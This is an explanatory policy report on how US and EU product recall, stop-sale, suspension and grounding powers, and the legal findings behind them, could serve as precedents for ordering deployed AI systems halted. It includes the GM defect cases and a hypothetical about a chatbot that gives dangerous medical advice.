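# Product recall and stop-sale powers as precedents for ordering AI systems halted

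## What does it mean to order a product off the market?

A product recall is an action to repair, replace, refund or take back goods that have already reached the people who use them. Governments can force recalls, and the same officials can usually also stop sales, suspend a licence, warn the public, or ask a court to seize goods. In the United States, separate agencies use these powers over cars, medicines, food, aircraft, pesticides and household products. Governments have begun to turn to similar powers over artificial intelligence, and in June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) offline. Regulators have decades of experience stopping products that people already own and rely on, and this report examines how that experience applies to halting an AI system already in use.

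A 2025 recall of infant formula illustrates how the older powers work. On 8 November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that ByHeart, a small maker of powdered formula, conduct a voluntary recall. Thirteen babies in ten states, all fed ByHeart formula, had fallen ill with infant botulism, in which a bacterial toxin weakens the muscles and can stop breathing. The company agreed that day to recall two lots. Three days later, after more cases and a preliminary positive test on an opened can in California, ByHeart recalled every can and single-serve stick on the market at the FDA's request. The final count in the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) is 48 infants in 17 states. All were hospitalized and none died.

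Recalled formula remained in some shops after 11 November. Over the following weeks investigators made more than 4,000 store checks and found it in over 175 locations across 36 states, in one case more than three weeks after the recall, the FDA reported on 15 December. Target told the agency that it had blocked the barcodes on 11 November. An investigator found the formula in a New Hampshire branch five days later, according to States Newsroom, and some staff said they had not heard of the recall. In its December statement, the FDA dated the last report of formula on a shelf to 26 November. That date does not fit the agency's own updates, which listed chains with continuing reports on 3 December and described the reports as continuing in January 2026. Amazon's customer records showed that cans had also gone to 21 countries and territories abroad.

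### The regulators

The FDA oversees human and animal medicines, vaccines, medical devices, most food, cosmetics and tobacco. New drugs, vaccines, high-risk medical devices and new tobacco products need its permission before sale. Most foods and cosmetics do not, and the agency polices them mainly once they are on the market.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates car safety. It sets safety standards, investigates defects and oversees manufacturers' recalls. Congress also requires it to publish a yearly list of completion rates, the share of recalled vehicles that owners have had fixed.

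The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates toys, furniture, appliances and thousands of other household goods. Congress created it in 1972 to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury", and defined "consumer product" broadly but excluded many goods that other agencies regulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The CPSC is a small body run by commissioners. It regained its quorum only on 8 September 2026, when the second of two new members took office, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

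Two more American agencies appear repeatedly in this report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots, and can ground a type of aircraft. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is relevant here mainly because it regulates pesticides, which nobody may sell in the United States until the agency has registered them.

The European Union has no single counterpart to the CPSC. Each member state designates its own market surveillance authorities, which inspect products and act against dangerous ones within that country. For ordinary consumer goods, they work under the general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023). Food, medicines, pesticides and most aircraft fall under separate rules. The regulation's factors for judging a product's safety include "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product", where the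 product has any.

### Seven things people call a recall

CPSC staff call every corrective action a "recall" because the public and the media respond more readily to that word, according to CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*. The remedies it covers range from a full refund to new instructions for using the product safely. Journalists also use the word for bans, warnings and groundings. All these actions differ most in which units they affect.

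| Action | Units in warehouses | Units in shops | Units in users' hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Firms stop shipping them | Sellers pull them | Owners can get a repair, replacement or refund, or send the product back |
| Withdrawal | Firms stop shipping them | Sellers pull them | No effect |
| Stop-sale order | Nobody who receives the order may ship or sell them | Same | Usually no effect; the US pesticide version can also forbid use |
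| Public warning | No legal effect | No legal effect | Owners get advice to stop using the product |
| Suspension of a licence | Sales stop while the suspension lasts | Same | Depends on the order, which may also forbid use |
| Grounding | New aircraft cannot enter service | Does not arise | Airlines may not fly the aircraft they own |
| Court-ordered seizure | Officers take them | Officers take them | Seldom reaches them |

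EU law distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal. A recall is any measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have, and a withdrawal is any measure to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. American usage is looser. In eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the FDA's regulations, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers illegal and would take legal action over. A correction can be a repair, a new label or an inspection, done wherever the product is. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means the product is unlikely to cause harm.

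The same American regulations use "market withdrawal" for a firm's removal of goods over a trivial violation or none, as in routine stock rotation. In Europe, a withdrawal may clear a dangerous product from every shop in a country. The European sense is more useful because it distinguishes goods still in the supply chain from goods that people have taken home.

Products are hard to recall once people have taken them home, as car recalls show. Under the federal vehicle safety statute (full text on govinfo), the manufacturer must fix the defect free of charge, choosing whether to repair the car, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. That duty begins when someone brings the car in, which the statute doesn't require private owners to do. The free remedy also lapses for cars first bought more than 15 years before the recall notice. The rules for businesses are stricter. A dealer may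 not deliver a new car with an open recall until the defect is fixed. A rental company must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of the notice, or 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 vehicles in its fleet.

Pesticide law reaches further, to users as well as sellers. The EPA can send a "stop sale, use, or removal" order to anyone who owns, controls or has custody of a pesticide, and after that nobody may sell, use or move it except as the order permits (OpenJurist, *7 U.S.C. § 136k*). A farmer with a single drum can therefore receive the same order as a wholesaler. The EPA also aims these orders at large sellers. On 3 June 2019 it ordered Amazon Services and Sirowl Technology to stop selling unregistered and misbranded pesticides. Amazon had already received such orders in August 2015 and January 2016.

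When a company will not cooperate, a regulator can often only warn the public. On 13 August 2026 the CPSC (2026) told owners of a plastic slide playset, model WPX-4, to stop using it immediately and throw it away. The set had openings that a child's torso could fit through but the head could not, and a 17-month-old had died. The Chinese manufacturer had "not agreed to an acceptable recall", so owners had no refund or repair to claim. The commission also asked them not to sell the set or give it away, but it could do little more through a warning.

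Suspending a licence removes the permission to sell a product but leaves existing stock where it is. In 2024 the EPA issued an emergency order suspending every registration for products containing DCPA, a weedkiller also sold as Dacthal. Suspension is also one of the grounds on which the agency may send stop-sale-and-use orders to people who already hold the product.

A grounding order takes aircraft already in service out of use, which a recall seldom does with cars. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and U.S. airlines had to park aircraft they had paid for. The order was easier to enforce because there were few operators, all held FAA certificates, and an airliner in flight is hard to hide.

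Courts can back up several of these measures. Under the pesticide statute, the government can sue the goods themselves, and if the judge condemns them, the court has them destroyed or sold. The consumer product statute lets a judge order a company to notify buyers and to recall, repair or replace the product or refund its price. It also allows seizure and condemnation. Seizure is practical for goods in a warehouse, but there are too few marshals to collect a product from half a million homes.

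### Permission before sale and powers after it

Some products, including new drugs, high-risk medical devices, pesticides and aircraft designs, need a regulator's permission before anyone may sell them. Most other goods do not. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and European makers of ordinary consumer goods analyze the risks themselves and keep the paperwork for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

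Regulators still need powers over approved products after they go on sale. Tests before sale involve limited numbers of people under controlled conditions, so a rare side effect or a fault that takes five years to develop will show up only in general use. Under the EU regulation, authorities presume that a product meeting the recognised standards is safe, but they may still act against it on evidence that it is dangerous.

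Approval does change the regulator's position when something goes wrong. An agency that licensed a product can suspend the licence, after which the product cannot legally be sold. Without a licence to suspend, the agency has to make its case about the product itself, often with less information than the manufacturer has. Most AI models, like toasters, have gone on sale without a licence.

Recalls can also be voluntary or mandatory, a distinction that matters throughout this report. In a mandatory recall, an official order or a court requires the company to act. In a voluntary one, the company starts the recall itself or agrees to it without a binding order. According to the FDA, a recall can be voluntary even when the agency has told the company that its product breaks the law and recommended the recall. The FDA can require recalls only in particular circumstances and for certain products,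 including foods, medical devices and biological products. ByHeart's recall was voluntary throughout. Nara Organics, a second formula maker with botulism cases among its customers, also recalled its products voluntarily. It agreed to a full recall in June 2026, one day after the FDA first contacted it (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026).

It is illegal for anyone to sell a consumer product under recall, whether the CPSC ordered the recall or a company voluntarily agreed to it with the agency. CPSC's *Guidelines for Retailers and Reverse Logistics Providers* (2013) makes sellers responsible for checking whether a product has been recalled. The FDA took a similar position in the ByHeart case, sending warning letters to four large retailers on 12 December 2025.

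### What "deployed" means for an AI system

A deployed AI system usually has three layers, often held by different companies, whereas a can of formula is made by one firm and is in one place at a time.

The model is at the bottom. Its core is its weights, a very large set of learned numbers that determine what output the model gives for a particular input. The weights are computer files, and anyone who has them and powerful enough computers can run the model.

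The layer above the model is the service that hosts it, which consists of the servers, the software that receives requests, the filters that screen out dangerous ones, the user accounts and the billing. The developer may run this service itself and may also let cloud companies offer the same model from their own data centres.

Other firms build products on top, which reach the hosting service through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. When a patient types a message into a clinic's booking assistant, for example, the firm that built the assistant adds its own instructions and passes the text to the hosting service. The service checks the firm's account, applies its filters and runs the text through the model, and the reply comes back the same way. The patient may not know which model wrote it, and the model's developer may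 be unaware that the clinic exists.

An AI system is therefore deployed once people outside the developer can use it through any of these layers, and a halt (an order that pauses, restricts or ends that use) must target one of them. If a regulator halts the clinic's assistant, the model keeps serving everyone else, including other products with the same fault. If it halts the model, the assistant stops, and so does every other product that depends on that model, including many that nobody has complained about. An order against the hosting service falls between the two, since a provider can cut off some users, countries or functions and leave the rest running, but the order may miss copies of the model that other companies host.

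How far a halt reaches depends above all on who has the weights. A hosted model, such as the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, runs only on servers its provider controls, and users receive only its answers over the internet. In the terms of the table above, every unit is still in the warehouse, so a provider that switches the model off both withdraws it and ends all use.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, and run them on their own or rented computers. An order to take the files off the developer's website works as a withdrawal. It stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have copies can go on running, altering and sharing them. A carmaker can write to registered owners about a recall, but the developer of an open-weight model generally has no list of who has copies.

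## What must a regulator show before it can order a recall?

Each recall statute names a finding that officials must make before they can order a recall. If a company agrees to a recall, as ByHeart did, the regulator doesn't have to establish that finding. If the company refuses, the regulator needs evidence for that specific finding, and for cars and household goods it may also have to convince a judge.

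| Product | Finding required | Who decides | Hearing before the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | A safety-related defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard | Secretary of Transportation, through NHTSA | Yes, the manufacturer presents its case before the final decision |
| Consumer products: "substantial product hazard" | A broken safety rule or a defect, either of which creates a substantial risk of injury | CPSC commissioners | Yes, a formal one |
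| Consumer products: "imminently hazardous" | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | A federal judge, after the CPSC sues | The court case is the hearing, but the CPSC can order sales to stop once it has sued |
| Food, except infant formula | Reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death | FDA commissioner | The order to stop distribution comes first, a hearing within 2 days, and the recall order after that |
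| Medical devices | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA | The stop order comes first, a hearing within 10 days, and the recall order after that |
| Vaccines, blood and other biological products | A batch presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health | FDA | Formal hearing rules apply, though the statute calls for an immediate order |
| Medicines | No general recall power; for controlled substances, the same finding as for devices | FDA | For controlled substances, the stop order comes first and a hearing within 10 days |
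| Pesticides: stop-sale order | Reason to believe, from inspection or tests, that the product violates the law | EPA | No |
| Pesticides: suspension | Imminent hazard | EPA | Yes, an expedited one on request, except in an emergency |
| Aircraft | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design | FAA | Usually a period for public comment, which the FAA can skip when the danger is urgent |
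| EU consumer goods | Serious risk | National market surveillance authority | Usually at least 10 working days to respond |

These triggers rest on a broken rule, on a defect or on a level of risk. Several statutes combine two of them.

### Broken rules

The EPA can issue a stop-sale order for a pesticide without proving that it is dangerous. An inspector need only find an unregistered weedkiller on a shelf, or a label that differs from the one the agency approved. The evidence is the registration database and a photograph of the label.

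When a rule sets a numerical limit, the regulator must show by measurement that the product violates it. The EPA had certified that Chrysler's 1975 cars met emission standards, but later tests of cars in use showed that a substantial proportion did not. Much of the trouble came from sensitive carburetors that many dealers lacked the equipment to maintain properly. A federal appeals court upheld the EPA's recall order, according to the summary in ELR's *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980). The certificate did not protect Chrysler, because the standards also applied to cars on the road.

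Under food law, the FDA must show danger as well as a broken rule. Flour with too many insect fragments is legally adulterated, but it is unlikely to kill anyone, so the FDA could not order its recall. An undeclared peanut ingredient could justify an order. The FDA has had this power only since January 2011, and by statute it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. The U.S. Code has nearly the same wording for cosmetics. Infant formula, the product in the ByHeart case, falls under a separate statute with its own recall rules.

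The consumer product statute on govinfo also lets the CPSC list, by rule, visible features that automatically count as a substantial product hazard. The CPSC can list a feature only if effective voluntary standards already cover it and most of the industry complies. Hand-held hair dryers without immersion protection are on the list, so the commission does not have to show the danger again for each new model.

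### Defects

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary of Transportation can order a recall for a safety-related defect even if the car meets all federal standards. The secretary must first send the manufacturer an initial decision with the information behind it and hear the manufacturer's case before making a final decision. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to sue and prove its case to a judge, who considers the evidence afresh.

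For household goods, the defect must also create a substantial risk of injury. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can rely on the pattern of the defect, the number of defective units sold or the severity of the risk. A rare fault in a product found in millions of homes or a deadly fault in a few thousand units can qualify. CPSC staff can reach only a preliminary view. The commissioners make the formal finding and must offer a hearing first, according to JD Supra, a publisher of law firms' briefings.

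Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, the FDA can order the repair, replacement or refund of a medical device only if it finds that the device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and that a warning would not be enough. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the maker did not properly design or build the device by the state of the art at the time, and that the risk was not caused by someone else's careless installation, maintenance or use. The FDA therefore cannot use this power against a device that met the state of the art when it was made, even if the device later proves very dangerous.

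To order a tobacco recall, the FDA must show that the product has a manufacturing or other defect "not ordinarily contained in tobacco products on the market", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA’s Authority to Recall Products*. Congress set this limit because cigarettes are dangerous even when they are made correctly.

### Levels of risk

The FDA has a quicker power over devices, and it need not identify a fault to use it. Once it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distribution and to tell hospitals to stop using the device. The FDA's regulations define "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, and they give the company a chance to consult the agency before it issues the order. After a hearing, the FDA can also order a recall, though the recall may not take devices from individual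 patients.

The CPSC must go to court to use its strongest power. According to the text on govinfo, it can file a suit against an imminently hazardous product even when a safety rule already covers that product, and the judge can order a recall. If the judge decides the product is not imminently hazardous, the commission must cancel any order it has issued in the meantime.

For aircraft, the finding includes a forecast that others of the same type could develop the defect. If FAA engineers trace a crack in one wing to the design, the agency can order inspections of every aircraft of that type, including those with no crack yet.

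Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's main law on market surveillance, requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it poses a serious risk and they have no other effective way to remove that risk. A risk is serious if it calls for rapid action by the authorities, taking into account the product's normal and foreseeable use, even if the harm would take years to appear. Authorities must base this finding on a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and its likelihood. They cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer rival product exists.

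Statutes also differ on whether the regulator must weigh the costs of acting. When the EPA suspends a pesticide, it must weigh the product's benefits against its harm, because the legal definition of an imminent hazard depends on whether the effects are unreasonable. The CPSC is expressly exempt from comparing the costs of a recall with its benefits.

The FDA cannot order a recall of most medicines, so the law sets no trigger for one. The consumer group Public Citizen said most people would be shocked to learn this, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, confirmed at a House hearing that the agency lacks this power, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade advocacy group. Representative Frank Pallone had asked about contaminated eye drops from India that had blinded some people and killed one. The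 main exception is controlled substances, such as opioids, for which the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* contains a trigger like the one for devices. On 18 March 2026 Representative Dexter introduced a bill, *H. R. 7980* (2026), to extend the recall power to all drugs.

### How courts decided what a "defect" is

The vehicle safety law defines a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". This definition is circular, so judges had to work out what the term means, mostly in cases against General Motors.

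GM fitted 810,000 three-piece wheels to about 200,000 pickup trucks of the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke on the road. In 1970 NHTSA's predecessor directed the company to notify owners of a defect. GM refused, and the government sued. Its evidence was sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels, about 1 in 1,900 of those fitted. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures, about 1 in 540, if it had contacted every owner known to have reported one.

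In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), GM blamed part failures on owners who had overloaded their trucks with heavy campers. It argued that only failures within the load limits in the owner's manual should count. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever the cause, and the trial judge agreed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes any reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners. Ordinary wear does not count, so a brake lining that wears thin with age is not defective.

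A number of failures is "significant" if it is not trivial. To decide that, a court considers how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much safety depends on the part. The failures will normally be a small percentage of the parts made. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government has to prove a significant number of failures but not their cause. The manufacturer must then prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused them.

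Much of the evidence on foreseeable abuse came from GM itself. Its lawyer had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A plate on each truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, but the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. A 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. The judges gave a load of 12,000 pounds as an example of abuse GM could not have been expected to foresee.

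The government won most of the argument about the definition of a defect but did not win the case. Some of the owners whose accounts it relied on had described heavy overloading, including one truck that weighed 9,700 pounds loaded. The appeals court therefore reversed the judgment and sent the case back so that GM could argue gross abuse at trial. In November 1975, in *United States v. General Motors Corp*, the D.C. Circuit also set aside a $100,000 penalty against the company.

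The government then won outright in 1977, in a case over Cadillac steering parts called pitman arms. GM admitted that the parts broke but said they did so only in slow maneuvers such as parking. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* held that the government should have won without a trial, because drivers lost control whenever the part failed. GM also lost a case that year over a carburetor fault that had caused at least 70 engine fires, in which the D.C. Circuit took a "commonsense" approach to unreasonable risk.

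The government lost its next big case outright, over the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars. Drivers complained that the rear wheels locked too early when they braked and that the car then spun. NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints by early 1985. Twelve drivers testified at the trial, and the judge accepted that more than 1,400 others would have given similar accounts. GM's own test drivers had reported the problem before the car went on sale. The trial took 113 days in court, and the D.C. Circuit upheld GM's win in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

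A wheel that snaps has plainly failed, but a car with working brakes can skid because the driver pressed too hard or the road was wet. Of the reported skids, 82.5% were on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government therefore had to show that these cars skidded when a sound car would not have. Drivers could describe what had happened, but they could not judge how much the road, the tires and their own braking had contributed.

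The physical evidence favored GM. The company and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars, including 71 that had drawn complaints, against 528 comparable cars. No test found a mechanical cause or reproduced the skids, and the X-cars' rear wheels locked no more readily than those of the other cars.

The number of complaints was also unreliable. In January 1983 NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. The agency had arranged for the car to skid on a slippery surface and told the driver not to correct it, but did not tell the networks this. GM and NHTSA received more skidding reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast they had received only 124 reports about the 611,651 cars still at issue after GM's two voluntary recalls, or roughly 1 for every 4,900 cars. Investigations of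 other cars with similar complaint rates had ended without finding a defect.

The judges ruled narrowly, saying that consumer complaints could be enough to prove a defect in another case. They also said that NHTSA did not have to give an engineering explanation, although a court could count the lack of one against it. Difficulty telling driver error from a vehicle defect had already stopped NHTSA once. It had more than 23,000 reports of Ford transmissions slipping from park into reverse, but it settled without a recall because it doubted that it could prove a defect. Losing in court can also end other investigations. In 1990, Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed 25 investigations that NHTSA had closed and found that the agency had dropped one after losing a federal appeal and three more because they resembled the lost case.

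### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 50,000 conversations

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 50,000 conversations, such as telling someone to double a painkiller dose or to sleep off the symptoms of a stroke. If the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, it gives about 200 such answers a day, or 73,000 a year. Each one looks like an isolated mistake to the person who receives it.

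A regulator that must prove a rule was broken may find no rule that applies. Ordinary product law sets no limit on how often a chatbot may be wrong (later sections cover the newer AI statutes). Medical device law covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and this company will say that it sells a general assistant. Legislators could set a maximum error rate, and an agency could then sample the product in use, as the EPA did with Chrysler's cars. But if 1 in 50,000 conversations produces a dangerous answer, a tester needs about 150,000 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, and people with medical knowledge have to judge the replies. A ban on all dangerous answers would be much easier to enforce, but probably no chatbot could comply.

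The wheels case is more promising, because 73,000 failures a year is not trivial. But the outcome depends on what counts as a unit. Per conversation, the chatbot fails about 26 times less often than GM's wheels did on the proven figures. However, a person who has 100 conversations a year has about a 1 in 500 chance of getting at least one dangerous answer that year, close to the 1 in 540 that the government's statistician projected for the wheels. The wheels case doesn't settle which count to use, because a chatbot can fail the same person repeatedly, unlike a wheel, which breaks once.

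The company would also point to its warning that the chatbot is no substitute for a doctor. GM made the same argument about the load tables in its manuals and lost. People predictably ask chatbots about their health despite such warnings, so a court following the wheels case would probably treat those questions as normal use. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, is closer to the 12,000-pound load, though some jailbreaks are so common that a developer should expect them.

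Proving that the chatbot caused the failure would be harder, for the same reason it was hard in the X-car case. The answer depends partly on what the user typed, and a user who left out a kidney condition contributed to the result. NHTSA had to rely on drivers' memories, but investigators of a chatbot could read the whole conversation if the provider keeps its logs and hands them over. However, chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer the next day. The company would show the court thousands of safe answers, just as GM presented hundreds of ordinary stops.

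The company would also compare itself with its rivals. If their chatbots give dangerous advice just as often, the X-car ruling would support the company's case, and a trigger like the one for tobacco would not be met. If the regulator believes a rival's chatbot gives dangerous advice half as often, the regulator would need around 2.4 million test conversations with each chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

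A risk trigger avoids the argument about cause, but "reasonable probability" has no clear meaning here. The chance that any one conversation contains dangerous advice is 0.002%, while the chance that somebody gets such advice today is almost 100%. The FDA defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, so the regulator loses if the question is about one conversation and has a strong case if it is about the whole service. Dangerous advice also may not lead to injury. If 1 in 100 recipients follows it, two people a day are at risk, and if half do, a hundred are. The regulator would need to know how many follow it, but a patient who reached the hospital late may never mention the chatbot.

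The regulator would then have to decide whether to count the other 49,999 conversations. It could ignore them under a law like the CPSC's, but would have to consider them under one like the pesticide law. The device statute requires a narrower comparison: the FDA may not recall a device from hospitals if taking it away would endanger patients more than leaving it in use. For a chatbot, that comparison depends on how many people would otherwise call a doctor, ask a worse chatbot, or not ask anyone.

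## Why are nearly all recalls voluntary?

Regulators seldom have to prove any of these findings, because companies nearly always recall a product before they are ordered to. A company that recalls voluntarily keeps some control over the remedy, timing and wording, and the agency avoids a hearing and perhaps a trial. Both sides know what the agency could order, so the power affects the outcome even when the agency doesn't use it.

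### How many recalls rest on an order

The clearest figures are for medical devices. Manufacturers began 3,934 device recalls in US fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the FDA ordered none of them, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). In 3,788 cases the manufacturer had found the problem itself. The FDA spotted a violation first in 145 cases and sent a formal request in the remaining one. The FDA has ordered only four device recalls since Congress gave it that power in 1990, the last in 1992. They covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

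The FDA also rarely orders food recalls. It issued its first order in 2018, seven years after it gained the power, and reported no orders or threatened orders for fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*. Companies recalled food 537 times in fiscal 2025, out of 2,160 recalls of all FDA-regulated products, according to a tally of the agency's data in Marler Blog's *FDA told the country not to believe the fake news* (2026).

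Official pressure is more visible in car recalls. NHTSA (2026) recorded 997 recalls of vehicles, tires, child seats and equipment in 2025. It does not count orders separately, but it marks the recalls it "influenced", typically by investigating. The 123 influenced recalls were about an eighth of the total but covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million units recalled. A few huge recalls can swing the share of units in any one year, but since 2005 influenced recalls have made up 14% of all recalls and 44% of units. Carmakers evidently find many small defects on their own.

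The CPSC (2026) announced a record 542 recalls and warnings for household products in 2025. In *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, the consultant Don Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls, excluding warnings, and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. The CPSC therefore had no agreed recall to announce in more than a fifth of these cases. Recalls look almost entirely voluntary partly because, when a company refuses, the CPSC usually issues a warning, which is not counted as a recall.

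| Products | Period | Recalls | Orders and official pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, tires, child seats and equipment | 2025 | 997 | NHTSA influenced 123; no separate count of orders |
| Household products | 2025 | 422 | About 120 further cases ended in a warning |
| Food under the FDA | Fiscal 2025 | 537 | First order in 2018; none in fiscal 2024 |
| Medical devices | Fiscal 2020–2024 | 3,934 | No orders, one formal request |

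### From first report to agreed recall

The bargaining usually begins with a report the company is legally required to make. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the CPSC "immediately" when they have information suggesting that a product violates a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The commission's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure may first investigate, normally for no more than 10 working days.

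A carmaker must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. The company itself makes that determination, so a manufacturer that keeps studying a problem can argue that the five days have not begun. Medical device makers must report a correction or removal made to reduce a health risk within 10 working days of starting it, according to GAO.

Companies that fail to report hazards can face large penalties. In 2026, the CPSC announced that the treadmill maker Johnson Health Tech Trading had agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a fall hazard immediately. The legal maximum for a related series of violations was $17.15 million. The CPSC also listed among its 2025 achievements $38.4 million in civil penalties and restitution, and the first criminal case carrying possible prison time under the act to end with executives being sentenced. The executives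 worked for the US arm of a Chinese electronics firm.

After receiving a report or a series of complaints, officials ask for test results, sales figures and injury records, and may test samples themselves. CPSC staff can then make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. They skip that step under the commission's Fast Track program if the company proposes a recall and is ready to begin it within 20 working days. Companies have good reason to avoid an official finding, because an injured customer's lawyer would want to show it to a jury.

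If the company hesitates, officials can raise the possibility of an order, a lawsuit or a public warning. The two sides then settle the remedy and what customers will be told. At the CPSC they normally negotiate the text of a joint press release. A device maker that initiates a recall writes its own plan, including whom it will notify and how. FDA staff review the plan and suggest changes, but they told GAO they have no legal authority to require them. In an ordered recall the FDA can make whatever changes it thinks necessary, so a company has more say over the plan if it agrees early.

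A company may also agree to only part of what the agency wants. In January 2026 the FDA told ZMB Enterprises that two of its supplements, the Addall XR Shot drink and Addall XL capsules, contained unlawful or undeclared stimulants and other ingredients, and recommended recalling both. The firm agreed to recall only the drink. The FDA then told the public to throw both products away (FDA, 2026).

### USPlabs and Triangle

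The FDA's power to order food recalls shows how much difference a credible threat of an order can make. Before ordering a recall, the agency must send the company a letter offering it the chance to recall the product voluntarily. In *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, the lawyers Kaur and Ellison (2018) report that the agency had sent only three such letters by April 2018. The first went to Kasel Associates Industries in February 2013 over pet treats contaminated with salmonella, and Kasel recalled them.

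The second went to USPlabs, a Texas company that sold the dietary supplement OxyElite Pro. In 2013 doctors in Hawaii began seeing patients with severe hepatitis that no virus explained. Investigators identified 97 cases, and 72 of those patients had taken an OxyElite Pro product. At least 47 went to the hospital, at least three needed a liver transplant, and one died, according to FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015).

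In a warning letter on 11 October 2013, the FDA told USPlabs it had broken the rules by selling a supplement with a new ingredient, aegeline, without giving the agency the required evidence of safety. USPlabs said it would stop marketing the product out of caution, but it dismissed the suspicions as "speculation and unscientific theories" (quoted in RAPS, *USPlabs Succumbs to Regulatory Pressure*, 2013). It did not recall what it had already sold.

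FDA reviewers read the medical records of 46 patients and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill, 17 of them with no other supplement. The agency concluded that the product met the legal trigger for a mandatory recall, and its letter of 6 November told USPlabs that the agency could order distribution to stop. The company announced a recall three days later and added another flavor on 19 November. The earlier warning letter had not led to a recall in 29 days. The new medical evidence may also have helped persuade the company, so the recall cannot be credited to the threat alone.

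Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Nevada company, would not voluntarily recall its powdered kratom, which comes from a plant with opioid-like effects. Six samples tested positive for salmonella, two collected by Oregon officials and four by the FDA. The company refused investigators access to its records, and employees would not discuss the results. On 30 March 2018 the FDA sent its letter, with a 24-hour deadline. On 31 March it ordered Triangle to stop distribution and offered a hearing, which the company did not request. On 3 April the agency announced the first mandatory food recall in its history. The FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, cited "the refusal of this company to voluntarily act", according to CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*.

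The procedure took four days, partly because Triangle never contested it. An order could also cover more than the samples that had failed. This one covered every food containing powdered kratom that Triangle had made, processed, packed or held. Defying it would have exposed the company to fees, civil penalties and a separate charge of breaking the food law.

### Publicity as a threat

The CPSC has no equally quick order, so its strongest immediate threat is often to go public. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits this by requiring the commission to take reasonable steps to ensure that what it publishes about an identifiable company's product is accurate and fair. The commission must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment, though it can shorten the notice if it finds that public health and safety require it. The company can also sue to stop publication.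 The commission generally keeps reports filed under section 15(b) confidential until it has agreed a remedy or brought a case.

Peloton tested these limits in 2021. Its Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under the back of the machine, and a six-year-old had died. Peloton resisted a recall. On 17 April the CPSC, which knew of 39 incidents, invoked the health and safety exception and told households with small children or pets to stop using the machine. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading", but eighteen days later it agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills and offer full refunds. Its chief executive, John Foley, apologized for the company's first response.

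The later penalty case revealed that Peloton had been receiving reports since December 2018. It had more than 150 when it filed with the commission in March 2021, including reports of the child's death and 13 injuries. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million, about $16 million of it for late reporting and the rest for distributing machines after the recall.

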